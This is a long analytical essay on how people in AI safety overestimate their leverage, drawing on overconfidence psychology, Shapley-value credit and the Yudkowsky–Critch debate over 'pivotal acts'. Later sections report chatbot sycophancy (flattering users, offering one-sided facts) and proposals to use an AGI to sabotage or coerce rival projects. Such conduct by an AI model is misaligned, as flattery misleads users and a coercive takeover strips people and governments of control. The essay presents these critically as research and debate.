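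In a well-known example from baseball, Roberto Clemente got a hit in 40% of his first 45 attempts in 1970, an average of .400. The usual method, which shrinks the early averages of 18 players towards their common mean, predicted .290 for the rest of his season, and he finished with .346. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) replaced the normal prior with a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. This raised the prediction for Clemente to .314 and reduced the average squared error across all 18 players by 5%. The heavier tail also improved the prediction for Frank Robinson, who had the next-best start, but it made the predictions worse for Frank Howard and Jay Johnstone, who had started third and fourth. After 45 attempts, nobody could have told from the averages alone which of them was exceptional.

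The choice of prior makes a large difference to the researcher's 8-point estimate. Both priors in this table are centred on zero and place half of all comparable projects between −0.67 and 0.67 points.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate, normal prior | Adjusted estimate, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

Under the heavy-tailed prior, she keeps most of her 8 points if her estimate is fairly precise, but she loses more than 90% of them under either prior if it is rough. The bottom row applies to her because her estimate is a product of several guesses, and modest corrections to those guesses have already reduced it from 8 points to 0.2.

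Even there, which plan is better depends on the prior. Publishing is worth between 0.3 and 0.4 points under both priors, which is more than 0.12 but less than 0.6. The disagreement is therefore about how common extremely valuable projects are. The Cauchy prior implies that about one comparable project in 37 is worth 8 points or more, so a field with several hundred projects would have many that each close at least 8% of the gap between catastrophe and success. Under the normal prior, the chance of such a project is below one in a quadrillion. Both implications are hard to believe, so a sensible prior lies somewhere in between. A person who claims to be an outlier should be able to point to past projects that proved as valuable.

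titotal notes that heavy tails in the true values weaken the optimizer's curse, but heavy tails in the errors make it worse. Azevedo and colleagues could assume normal errors because their estimates came from large randomised tests, and companies can fit the prior to thousands of earlier results. An estimate of leverage in AI strategy has neither advantage, and one badly wrong assumption can throw it off by a factor of a thousand.

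### When several people claim the same result

Suppose the researcher has corrected all of this and her project will produce 100 units of value, but only if she and an engineer both work on it. Each has a counterfactual impact of 100 units, so together they can claim 200 units.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) proposes dividing the credit with a method from cooperative game theory. A person's Shapley value is the average amount of value they add when they join, taken over every possible order in which the participants could join. If the researcher joins first, she adds nothing, because there is no engineer yet. If she joins second, she adds 100. Her average is 50, and so is the engineer's. Shapley values always add up to the total value produced.

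Double-counting can lead to bad choices as well as inflated reputations. In one of Sempere's examples, twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units, which fails if any of them is missing, or work alone on projects worth 10 units each. If everyone expects the others to join, each person compares a counterfactual impact of 100 with one of 10 and joins too. The group then produces 100 units instead of the 200 it would have produced if everyone had worked alone. A person choosing by Shapley value would compare 5 with 10 and work alone.

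But Shapley values can also give the wrong answer when other people's decisions are already fixed, and the counterfactual is then the right guide for an individual decision. If the other nineteen have irrevocably committed to the joint project, the twentieth faces a choice between adding 100 units and adding 10, and should join. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit, or for a group deciding together what to do. A funder who instead adds up the counterfactual claims of twenty grant recipients will think the field has achieved far more than it has.

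### Replaceable people

Counterfactual impact is also smaller when somebody else would have done the work. Sempere notes that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, so neither had any counterfactual impact on whether it existed. Each may have affected when it spread and in what form. Most useful discoveries are like this, and a discoverer can often claim credit only for the time saved. The researcher's rivals are within a year of finding her method, so two years of secrecy would use up her whole lead.

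The same applies to jobs. Suppose a post at an AI company lets whoever holds it produce 100 units, and three equally good candidates with nothing else to do apply for it. Whoever gets the job has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value gives 75 units to the company, which created the post, and 8.3 to each candidate. Real candidates differ, and if the successful one is 10% better than the runner-up, the difference is worth about 10 units. Whatever the runner-up does instead may raise or lower that figure. A successful candidate who reports the full 100 overestimates their impact about tenfold, even if they describe their own work accurately.

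Replaceability is less convincing as an excuse for harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had at first held back, causing 10 million units of damage in total. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, which would leave nobody responsible. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units of damage. An AI company makes the same argument when it says its competitors would have built the same dangerous system, and those competitors can say the same about it.

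### Large effects in the wrong direction

All of these corrections reduce the size of an estimate, but a plan with a positive estimate can also do harm. The optimizer's curse makes this more likely. If the researcher has overlooked a serious danger in one of her ten plans, her estimate for that plan will be too high, and the plan will be more likely to rank first. The top-ranked plan is therefore more likely than the others to have a flaw she hasn't thought of.

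How much this matters depends on how bad failure can be. An investor can reasonably back twenty risky start-ups in the hope that one succeeds, because each failure loses only the money invested in it. But a campaign to change how governments treat AI could delay useful safety techniques, concentrate control of AI in a few hands or worsen relations between countries, and the more influential it becomes, the more harm it could do. A high chance of being pivotal is therefore a reason to check more carefully whether such a campaign would help or harm.

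Yudkowsky's record is a good test of how independent the size of a person's impact can be of its direction. In 2010, a critic feared that Yudkowsky's grand claims would drive supporters away, but his ideas reached some of the most powerful people in technology. The critic's one-in-a-billion estimate would have been a very poor measure of his future importance.

His plan to build Friendly AI did not succeed. In 2020 his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed, and by 2024 it was mostly trying to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of more powerful systems. Other people built those systems. The critic looks right so far on that narrow question. His influence came through advocacy and contacts, which the critic had explicitly left out of the estimate.

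### Did the alarm speed AI up?

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears think this influence may have done more harm than good. They argue that warning about powerful AI drew in ambitious people who then founded the companies he feared. The warning that whoever builds advanced AI first could decide the future also gives such people a reason to try to be first. His own plan may have set an example, since it also involved building advanced AI before anyone else. A longtime LessWrong contributor recalls telling him at the time that the plan was very unlikely to work and would probably backfire in this way.

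The most direct evidence for the charge is a 2023 Twitter post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman said he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Elon Musk has said he helped found OpenAI because he thought Google was not worried enough about safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over similar concerns. So fear of dangerous AI was part of the reason at least two of the leading companies were founded, and Yudkowsky had done a great deal to spread that fear.

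Altman's remark is imperfect evidence. It was partly a taunt at a man who was calling for Altman's company to stop, and people are not always reliable about why they did something years earlier. And while it shows that Yudkowsky was involved, it doesn't show what would have happened without him. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, two years before the company began, and might well have found another investor. Musk and Altman had also read Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case to a wider audience. If Yudkowsky, Thiel, Musk and Altman were each necessary for some part of this, giving Yudkowsky all the blame repeats the double-counting that inflates claims of credit.

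The technical history also counts against the charge. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on graphics chips, and large technology companies began hiring researchers and buying companies in the field. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither group was responding to warnings about extinction. Given results like these, investors would probably have put large sums into AI anyway, though perhaps a few years later and with different people in charge.

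Some critics also question the founders' motives. They believe the founders mainly wanted power or status, and that mistrust of Google, or of each other, gave them a respectable reason to pursue it. If so, they would probably have found another reason even if nobody had warned them about AI, and Yudkowsky affected the race less. If they were sincere, he affected it more, but he also deserves some credit for the precautions their companies take.

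There is fairly strong evidence that Yudkowsky's alarm affected who founded the leading companies, and much weaker evidence that it brought powerful AI forward by more than a few years. Even if we knew its effect on timing, we still wouldn't know whether his influence was good or bad overall. The same warnings helped create the field of AI safety and persuaded many of the people who now work in it, and nobody knows how to weigh their work against a lost year or two of preparation. In terms of the expression (p₊ − p₋) × S, Yudkowsky probably had an unusually high chance of being pivotal, but people who have known his work for more than a decade still disagree about whether p₊ was larger than p₋.

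## How the wish to matter changes what people believe

The optimizer's curse would inflate the researcher's estimate even if she didn't care whether she was important. Most people who work on AI risk probably do care. Many gave up another career for it and would like to find that the sacrifice was worth it.

Someone who only wants good news would like to hear that AI is safe, but someone who wants to matter has a reason to prefer hearing that the danger is severe, that few people understand it and that their own plan might avert it. A bleak forecast can therefore be flattering, because it raises S, the stakes in the expression for leverage. The forecast may still be correct, but its bleakness doesn't prove that the forecaster was free of wishful thinking.

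### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a particular conclusion can't simply decide to believe it, so they try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The wish affects which memories they search for and which rules of inference they apply. A student who hopes to do well may remember more past successes than failures, and may work out a theory of why people with their personality tend to succeed. The student feels objective and doesn't notice that they have used only part of what they know and could perhaps have justified the opposite conclusion.

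The need for a plausible case also limits what people can believe. In Kunda's view, people often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments for them are strong. If the researcher's tool fails a test in front of her, she will struggle to keep believing that it works. But she could make a plausible case that her chance of being pivotal is 2%, and another that it is 10%, and nothing that happens next month will show which is right. A wish can therefore most easily bias the parts of her estimate that she can't check, such as what her rivals will do and whether success would help or harm.

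Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who wanted to be accurate. Those who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, however, this worked only if people were told before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements.

Psychologists in the 1970s objected that people could overrate themselves without any wish to do well. A student with a good record has reason to expect more success, so a hopeful forecast may come from past experience alone. To show that a wish is responsible, an experimenter has to create the wish in only some people and show everyone the same evidence. Most of the well-known findings on inflated self-assessment don't come from such experiments.

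### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, separated three errors that researchers had often treated as one. *Overestimation* is thinking that one has done, or will do, better than is true. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking that one is better than others. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are correct. The researcher overestimates if she gives her tool too high a chance of working, overplaces herself if she wrongly thinks her group is ahead of its two rivals, and is overprecise if she is certain that her chance of being pivotal lies between 8% and 12%.

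The first two errors often go in opposite directions. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their performance but wrongly believe they did better than others.

Moore and Healy explain this by saying that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. Suppose everyone expects to get five answers right on a ten-question quiz, but the quiz is hard and everyone gets two. A typical person can tell that it went badly but not how badly, and guesses three. They know even less about how the others did, so their guess for the others stays closer to the original expectation, at four. They have overestimated their own score and also placed themselves below average. Both errors arise without any wish to look good, from the same shrinkage towards a typical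 value that Karnofsky recommended for charity estimates.

Preventing an AI catastrophe is very hard, so on this account people in the field would overestimate their chances of success and underrate themselves relative to their colleagues. A researcher can sincerely believe she is less able than everyone around her and still greatly overestimate her leverage. Her modesty about her talent is therefore weak evidence that she has estimated her leverage accurately.

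Overprecision seems to be the most persistent of the three, and it undermines the main remedy for the optimizer's curse. Suppose the error in the researcher's 8-point estimate has a standard deviation of 8, but she believes it is 2. With the normal prior used earlier, she will shrink the estimate to 1.6 points instead of 0.12, so her corrected figure will still be thirteen times too high.

### Claiming more than one's share

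In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly separately asked each spouse in 37 married couples how much responsibility they had for 20 activities, such as making breakfast, shopping and causing arguments. A couple's two shares of an activity should add up to 100%, but for 16 of the 20 the average total was higher. Other researchers have found similar overclaiming in fund-raising, academic work and sport.

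The couples claimed too much responsibility for unpleasant activities as well as pleasant ones, and memory explains this better than vanity does. Each partner had been present for all of their own work but only some of the other's, so they could recall more examples of their own.

Uneven memory causes a separate error from double-counting counterfactual impacts. If a researcher estimates her share of the work from what she remembers, her own late nights will come to mind more easily than her funder's negotiations or her engineer's failed prototypes. She may then conclude that the others would be easy to replace, and so raise her estimate of her own leverage without meaning to boast.

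The couples' totals show that somebody overclaimed, but they don't show who. If two colleagues each claim 60% of the credit, one of them may be right.

### Founders who expect to succeed

People who start businesses, like people who start AI safety projects, have chosen a risky plan, often left a job for it, and have to keep working without knowing how it will turn out. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, about two-thirds of them by starting the firm. The typical owner had been in business for a year and worked at least 60 hours a week.

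On average, the owners rated their own odds of success at 8.1 out of 10, and a third rated them 10 out of 10. They rated the odds of "any business like yours" at 5.9. Some 68% thought their own firm had better odds than similar firms, and only 5% thought it had worse.

Earlier research suggested that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. That comparison is rough, because the survey didn't define success and an owner who sells at a profit hasn't failed. The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is stronger evidence of overestimation. Some owners had good reason to expect to beat their competitors, but a large and varied group of firms can't, on average, do much better than firms like themselves.

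Better-prepared owners were barely more confident than the rest. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine factors that earlier studies had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave themselves.

Starting a business is difficult, so Moore and Healy's pattern suggests that owners would rate themselves below their peers. They didn't, and there are at least two possible explanations. Cooper and colleagues favoured *post-decisional bolstering*, the tendency to exaggerate the merits of an option after choosing it. The owners had already committed their money and time, and the survey didn't ask what they had believed beforehand.

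The other explanation is selection. People who think they would do no better than average mostly don't start firms, so a survey of owners leaves them out. This is the optimizer's curse applied to people instead of plans, and it doesn't require wishful thinking either. Many people at a conference of AI safety organisation founders would have overrated their prospects, even if people in general judged themselves correctly.

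### Power and the feeling of control

Some people in AI strategy hold real power, such as control over how a leading company tests its models. Having that power might make them feel that they can control other things too. In *Illusory Control* (2009), Nathanael Fast and three colleagues asked a few dozen students to write about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or something neutral. The students could then win money by predicting the roll of a die, and each chose whether to roll it themselves or let someone else. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with about two-thirds of the others. In another experiment, people in the role of manager felt they had more control over outcomes beyond their reach than people in the role of subordinate did.

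The sample was small, and someone may want to roll a die because they enjoy it, without believing they can influence the result.

Attempts to replicate other studies that used the same writing exercise give further reason for caution. One such study found that recalling power improved people's golf putting and dart throwing. FORRT's *Bullseye!*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt to replicate this with 603 people. The difference between the groups was 0.09 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.22), so there may have been no effect.

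In 2019, Mayiwar and Lai repeated another power study with 295 people instead of the original 113. They didn't reproduce its finding that power makes people more ready to act, and they found weaker effects on stereotyping. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new results largely supported theirs and that an unreliable measure could explain the weaker effects. Lammers and colleagues have also argued that the exercise depends on how easily a memory of power comes to mind.

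If so, the exercise is a poor way to study people who hold power every day and don't need to remember a time when they had it. Neither the original die experiment nor these replications can settle whether running a large AI project makes someone overrate their control over governments or competitors.

A similar claim, that choosing creates an illusion of control, has held up less well. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who had been given one, and textbooks took this as evidence for the claim. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested it in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, 794 people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated on a nine-point scale how likely they felt they were to win. The choosers averaged 5.49 and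 the others 5.45.

Klusowski and colleagues found that when choosers did feel luckier, the belief had come before the choice. Suppose a few people think the middle ticket is lucky. If they can choose, they take it and feel confident. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, most of them get a different one. The choosers then look more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change what anyone believed about the tickets.

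These experiments tested the effect of choice, not power, so they don't refute Fast's result. But they are a reason to doubt a common inference about AI safety, that choosing a project makes people more confident in it. People who chose their project are probably more confident in it than someone assigned to it would be, but much of that confidence may be why they chose it.

### Persuading oneself in order to persuade others

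Experiments that randomly gave some people a reason to be confident provide better evidence that a wish can change beliefs. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers had proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, since sincere believers give fewer signs of lying. *Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this with 288 people who took an intelligence test in groups of four. After the test, the researchers told half of the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing others, in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well.

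Before any meetings, all participants privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and the payment rules rewarded honest estimates. The half who expected to persuade someone gave an average of 62.0%, and the other half gave 57.8%. Half of each group is in the top two, so the correct average was 50%. Both halves were overconfident, but the prospect of persuading someone raised the average overestimate from about 8 points to 12.

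That result only just reached statistical significance, and removing one person in the comparison group who had given a 5% chance made it non-significant. A second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, which makes it much less likely that the first result was a fluke.

The experimenters also tested whether confidence helps people convince others. They gave each participant a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so luck made some people more confident and others less. Participants then met their interviewers and said a single sentence, stating how likely they thought they were to be in the top two. Each percentage point that the hint added to someone's confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of their chance by about 0.32 points. Part of this increase came from the number participants stated, and part seems to have come from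 their manner.

Together, the two results imply that expecting to persuade someone would improve an interviewer's estimate by only one or two points, since it raised confidence by 4 to 6. The experimenters had expected confidence to matter more to interviewers who had taken a short tutorial on spotting lies, but they found no clear effect in that group. If anything, those interviewers rated confident people lower.

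Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found one step in this process. Their participants were also more likely to overestimate their performance when the experimenters led them to expect to persuade others. When participants could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that were more likely to bring good news, which is the uneven search for evidence that Kunda described. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

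An audience's effect on people's judgement depends on what it rewards. Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they have to justify themselves, but his participants needed a judgement they could defend, whereas Schwardmann and van der Weele's needed a particular verdict. Soldà reports that people whose goal was to convince their peers became more overconfident than people whose goal was accuracy. Telling a researcher to explain her plan to others could therefore improve her estimate if they are there to examine the plan, or worsen it if they are there to fund it.

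Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion shortly before the debate. The debaters knew their side was assigned at random, and most had practice in arguing both sides, but their beliefs about relevant facts still shifted towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in its position. The shifts were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after the debaters had heard the other side for an hour, and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

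Anyone who leads an AI safety project has to do a lot of this kind of persuading. The researcher must convince four colleagues to join her, a funder to pay them and eventually a company to use the tool. In each conversation she has a reason to stress how much depends on the project. If she is like the debaters, she will come to believe more of what she says, even if she knew at first that she was exaggerating slightly.

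If a funder agrees to pay partly because an applicant seemed so sure, his agreement is not independent evidence that she was right. But she may treat it as evidence and become surer before she approaches the next funder. And if funders generally prefer confident applicants, the people running projects will be more confident on average than the applicants as a whole, whether or not their plans are better.

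The experiments don't show how large these effects become over years of fund-raising. A funder who reads a long proposal and calls the applicant's former colleagues has much more evidence than a single spoken sentence provides. Participants were motivated by money or by winning a debate, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone a wish to be important. The experiments do show that a motive to believe something can change private beliefs, which makes it plausible that a wish to matter does so too.

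### Testing a plan on a chatbot

People in AI strategy now also try out their plans on chatbots, which are always available and let them keep the plans from rivals. Chatbots tend to be *sycophantic*, meaning they agree with users and praise them more than the facts justify. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reported experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

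Flattery can also affect how people see themselves. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured people's views on political questions such as gun control and how certain they were of them. As Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs, or one instructed to challenge them. Short conversations with the validating chatbot made people's views more extreme, and made people more certain of them and more inclined to rate themselves above average in traits such as intelligence. The challenging chatbot made people less extreme and less certain, but they considered it highly biased and thought the validating one was unbiased.

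People became more certain because the chatbot gave them facts from only one side. Its praise made the conversations more enjoyable but did not raise their certainty. A strategist who asks a chatbot to drop the compliments may therefore still get a sober-sounding list of considerations that all favour the plan.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this by asking 557 participants to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. In a classic version of this puzzle, someone suspects that the rule is "each number is two more than the last", but any rising sequence fits. If a helper offers only examples such as 4, 6, 8 and 10, 12, 14, which fit both rules, the person grows more confident without getting any closer to the answer. In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot hindered discovery of the rule and raised confidence about as much as one instructed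 to confirm the user's guess.

Repeated conversations could make this worse. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user treats each agreeable reply as a little more evidence. Suppose the researcher gives her plan a 10% chance of being sound, and thinks a chatbot is twice as likely to approve of a sound plan as of an unsound one. Five approving replies would raise her estimate to 78%. If the chatbot would have approved of any plan, its approval is not evidence, and her estimate should still be 10%. The blog post overstates the problem by presenting this growth in confidence as guaranteed, however sceptical the user is at first. A user who understood that the chatbot approves of everything would not become more confident when it approved of her plan.

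Other experiments make sycophancy look less harmful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday tasks with one of four versions of a chatbot: an objective one, an ordinary one, and two with different degrees of sycophancy. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 on a five-point scale, and the rise didn't differ significantly between versions. But the odds of losing confidence were about five times as high with the objective version as with the ordinary one. People were also less satisfied with the objective version, and they trusted it less than the ordinary one. So people may avoid the chatbot most likely to talk them out of a bad plan.

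Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which a chatbot advised 1,500 people on decisions in 30 settings. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic and offered more points in favour of what each person already leaned towards. Its advice still moved people away from their first inclinations on average, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed had predicted. This may be because even a biased adviser mentions some objections that a person hadn't thought of.

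The results depend partly on what the chatbot replaces. If the researcher would otherwise consult nobody, she might first learn about the two rival groups from the chatbot. If she uses it in place of a critical colleague, she will probably hear fewer objections. The experiments involved short conversations about politics, quarrels, puzzles and everyday choices, averaging fewer than four exchanges in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. A strategist may discuss one plan with a chatbot for months, in a field where neither of them can look up the right answer.

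### How much applies to people in AI safety

Hardly anyone has measured these tendencies among people who work on AI safety. The evidence comes from students, married couples, small-business owners, competitive debaters and people who take online surveys. These studies do not establish whether the typical AI safety researcher overestimates their leverage, or by how much.

Some of the measurements would be easy to make, though none of them would measure leverage itself. A funder could ask each member of a finished project, separately, what share of the work they had done, and add up the answers. It could ask applicants for the odds that they will reach a specific goal within a year, and compare those odds with the results. To test for self-persuasion, it could ask for the odds before and after an applicant has spent a month raising money.

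Until someone does this, we can rely more on the direction of these effects than on their size. AI safety workers remember their own work better than other people's, as married couples do, and they have to persuade funders. They probably share the biases that affect experienced debaters with money at stake. But we can't use a 4-point shift in confidence about an intelligence test to calculate how much someone should correct their estimate of their effect on human extinction.

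The effects could be stronger in AI safety than in the laboratory. An intelligence test produces a score, but there is almost nothing to check a leverage estimate against, and people may care more about whether their life's work matters than about winning €15. The effects could also be weaker, because many people in the field have read about these biases, state their beliefs as probabilities and work with colleagues who enjoy finding mistakes. But knowledge can be a weak defence, as Seymour Fox's guess about the curriculum showed.

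Averages are also weak evidence about individuals. Some of the business owners who gave themselves 10 out of 10 presumably succeeded, and some of the people in the intelligence experiment who felt sure of being in the top two were right. To show that the researcher has overestimated her leverage, a critic still has to find the mistake in her estimate.

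## The pivotal act and the argument for acting alone

The plan to carry out a pivotal act depends on having much more leverage than the researcher's secret project does. Its supporters believe one group may have to decide, with a single action, whether humanity survives. They have also written out their reasons step by step, so critics can look for mistakes.

### The argument

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had heard the argument from dozens of people by the time he wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He sets it out in three steps:

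1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could kill everyone unless its developers very carefully *align* it, meaning that they give it aims compatible with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to shut the other projects down, by force if necessary.

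Force here could mean sabotaging competitors' computers, threatening them, or turning the public against them with mass propaganda.

Yudkowsky defended the reasoning in more detail two months later, in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that an agreement among the leading projects not to build AGI would only buy time, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He supposes that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Weaker and weaker groups would follow unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. A cautious group can't solve this by building an AI too weak to be dangerous, because that AI wouldn't stop a careless competitor six months later. Any AI strong enough to stop the competitor could also kill everyone if its developers had made a mistake.

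His usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He doesn't propose doing this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He chose an example he could disown because he considers every known pivotal act politically unacceptable.

The argument can lead people to accept enormous risks. Yudkowsky writes that he would take an AI that could carry out a pivotal act if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting those odds makes sense if extinction is otherwise almost certain, but would be a terrible mistake if it is unlikely.

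He thought a pivotal act was necessary, but he didn't think anyone was close to getting even that bargain. Most of *AGI Ruin* explains why, in his view, nobody knew how to align an AI powerful enough to carry out such an act.

### Critch's criticism

Critch accepts the first step, and would accept the second if it referred to what "the world" allows instead of what "the group" allows. With that change, the conclusion no longer follows, because the world includes governments and other institutions that could stop a dangerous project. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and then help those outsiders regulate AI.

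He also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. A company that plans to shut down all its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile relationship with everyone else, and other institutions won't want to work with the company. As it grows, its employees will start to distrust each other, since anyone who disagrees with the plan might betray it. Some will leave for competitors, who will learn of the plan. Those competitors will have more reason to reach AGI first, and may fear for their physical safety. If the company wins the race, its staff will want to use their new power quickly, before anyone can defend against it.

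Nobody has tested these predictions, because no leading company has openly adopted such a plan. Critch was relieved that the successful AI companies did not seem to share the idea. But he had met at least a dozen people who sincerely did, and others who joked about it in a way that left their real view unclear.

He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable the hardware of an out-of-control AI, because they would do less damage than explosives, but he objects to AI companies developing them. A company that used them would be invading other people's property with the help of an AI that might be deceiving it.

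### Comparing the chances

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the downsides of planning to act alone without comparing them with the alternative. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous or infectious to study them. Governments had seen frightening demonstrations of it and had plenty of ideas for regulating it, but hadn't banned it. Wentworth expected AI to be even harder to regulate, because its dangers are less obvious and there is far more money in it. He thought that a group aiming to act alone was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed than one aiming for joint action by governments, even after allowing for how others would react.

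That claim is stronger than it may sound, because multiple orders of magnitude means a factor of at least 100. Even if a group acting alone were certain to succeed, the chance of success through governments could be no more than 1%. If the group's chance is 10%, the governments' chance can be no more than 0.1%.

Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act without the years of preparation that would have to come before it. A simple comparison shows why they could not settle the matter. Let h be the chance that things go well if nobody prepares to act alone. If a group does prepare, let u be its chance of success. Let k be the chance that things go well anyway if it doesn't succeed, which will be lower than h if Critch is right about fear and racing. Preparing is then the better choice only if

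u + (1 − u) × k > h

If h is 0.1%, a group with only a 1% chance of success should prepare, even if doing so reduces k to zero, because there was almost no chance of a good outcome to lose. If h is 30% and preparing lowers k to 20%, the group would need a 12.5% chance of success to break even.

As these invented numbers illustrate, the case for acting alone depends heavily on h being tiny. A group that overestimates its own leverage is likely to set u too high because it trusts its own abilities, and h too low because it discounts everyone else's.

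There were also reasons to doubt that u was high. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asked what the group would do after destroying the chips. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their factories. To prevent that, the group would need an AI that could defeat the world's armies, and it might have to become a world government. An AI that could do all this safely seemed barely easier to build than a fully aligned one. Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips once would not be enough, and suggested that AI-driven propaganda might avoid angering governments. The commenter conceded that some people might have a workable plan they were keeping secret, but thought an outsider had to assign some probability to self-delusion.

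Another commenter thought that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that found itself able to carry one out perhaps should. The team would know from its own position that AGI was very near and that regulation had failed to stop it. It would then have to weigh the risk that its AI was unsafe against the risk that someone else would soon build an unsafe one. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in this calculation.

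At least two effects make a team that acts alone more likely to have misjudged its own AI. The first is the *unilateralist's curse*, the tendency for an action that any one of several groups could take alone to happen too often, because it takes only one group that overestimates its value. Even if five teams each weighed the risks honestly, the one most mistaken about its own AI would be the most likely to act. The second is that the team would have reached this position by winning a race, in which people who doubted that their AI was safe would have been more likely to slow down or leave.

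### Spreading the work over many institutions

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch agreed that humanity needs a large change of course but objected to relying on a single actor for all of it. He instead proposed a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each carry out part of the change.

Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and several states installed them on their own territory. He expects the process to be safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier in some ways, because the people involved would not keep alarming everyone else,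 though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had chosen his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

His questions are good ones. Countries that didn't want the network would find it nearly as coercive if several governments had built it. Another commenter asked what would happen if a system in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. A false alarm could start a war. Critch had asked readers to set aside whether the example would work, since his subject was how to bring about such an outcome. But that left him without a concrete process that would be enough to remove the danger.

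Supporters of pivotal acts couldn't point to a workable plan either. Yudkowsky's one concrete example was an act he didn't recommend, and he thought nobody could yet build an AI that would carry out any such act safely. The lack of a workable alternative is therefore a poor reason to prefer acting alone.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected on more practical grounds that each extra step or participant gives a plan another chance to fail and makes its mistakes harder to spot. He expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without these additions, so any further delay at the critical moment could be fatal. He also distinguished a project that causes no harm from one that leaves the world safer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the American drug regulator blocked some tests that might have been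 faulty, but the shortage of tests did far more damage.

Bensinger particularly disliked making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He argued that if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one, people should work out the details openly and in advance. That is a good reason to allow the discussion, but it doesn't answer Critch's point about intentions. A published analysis of pivotal acts gives competitors much less to fear than a company hiring people to carry one out.

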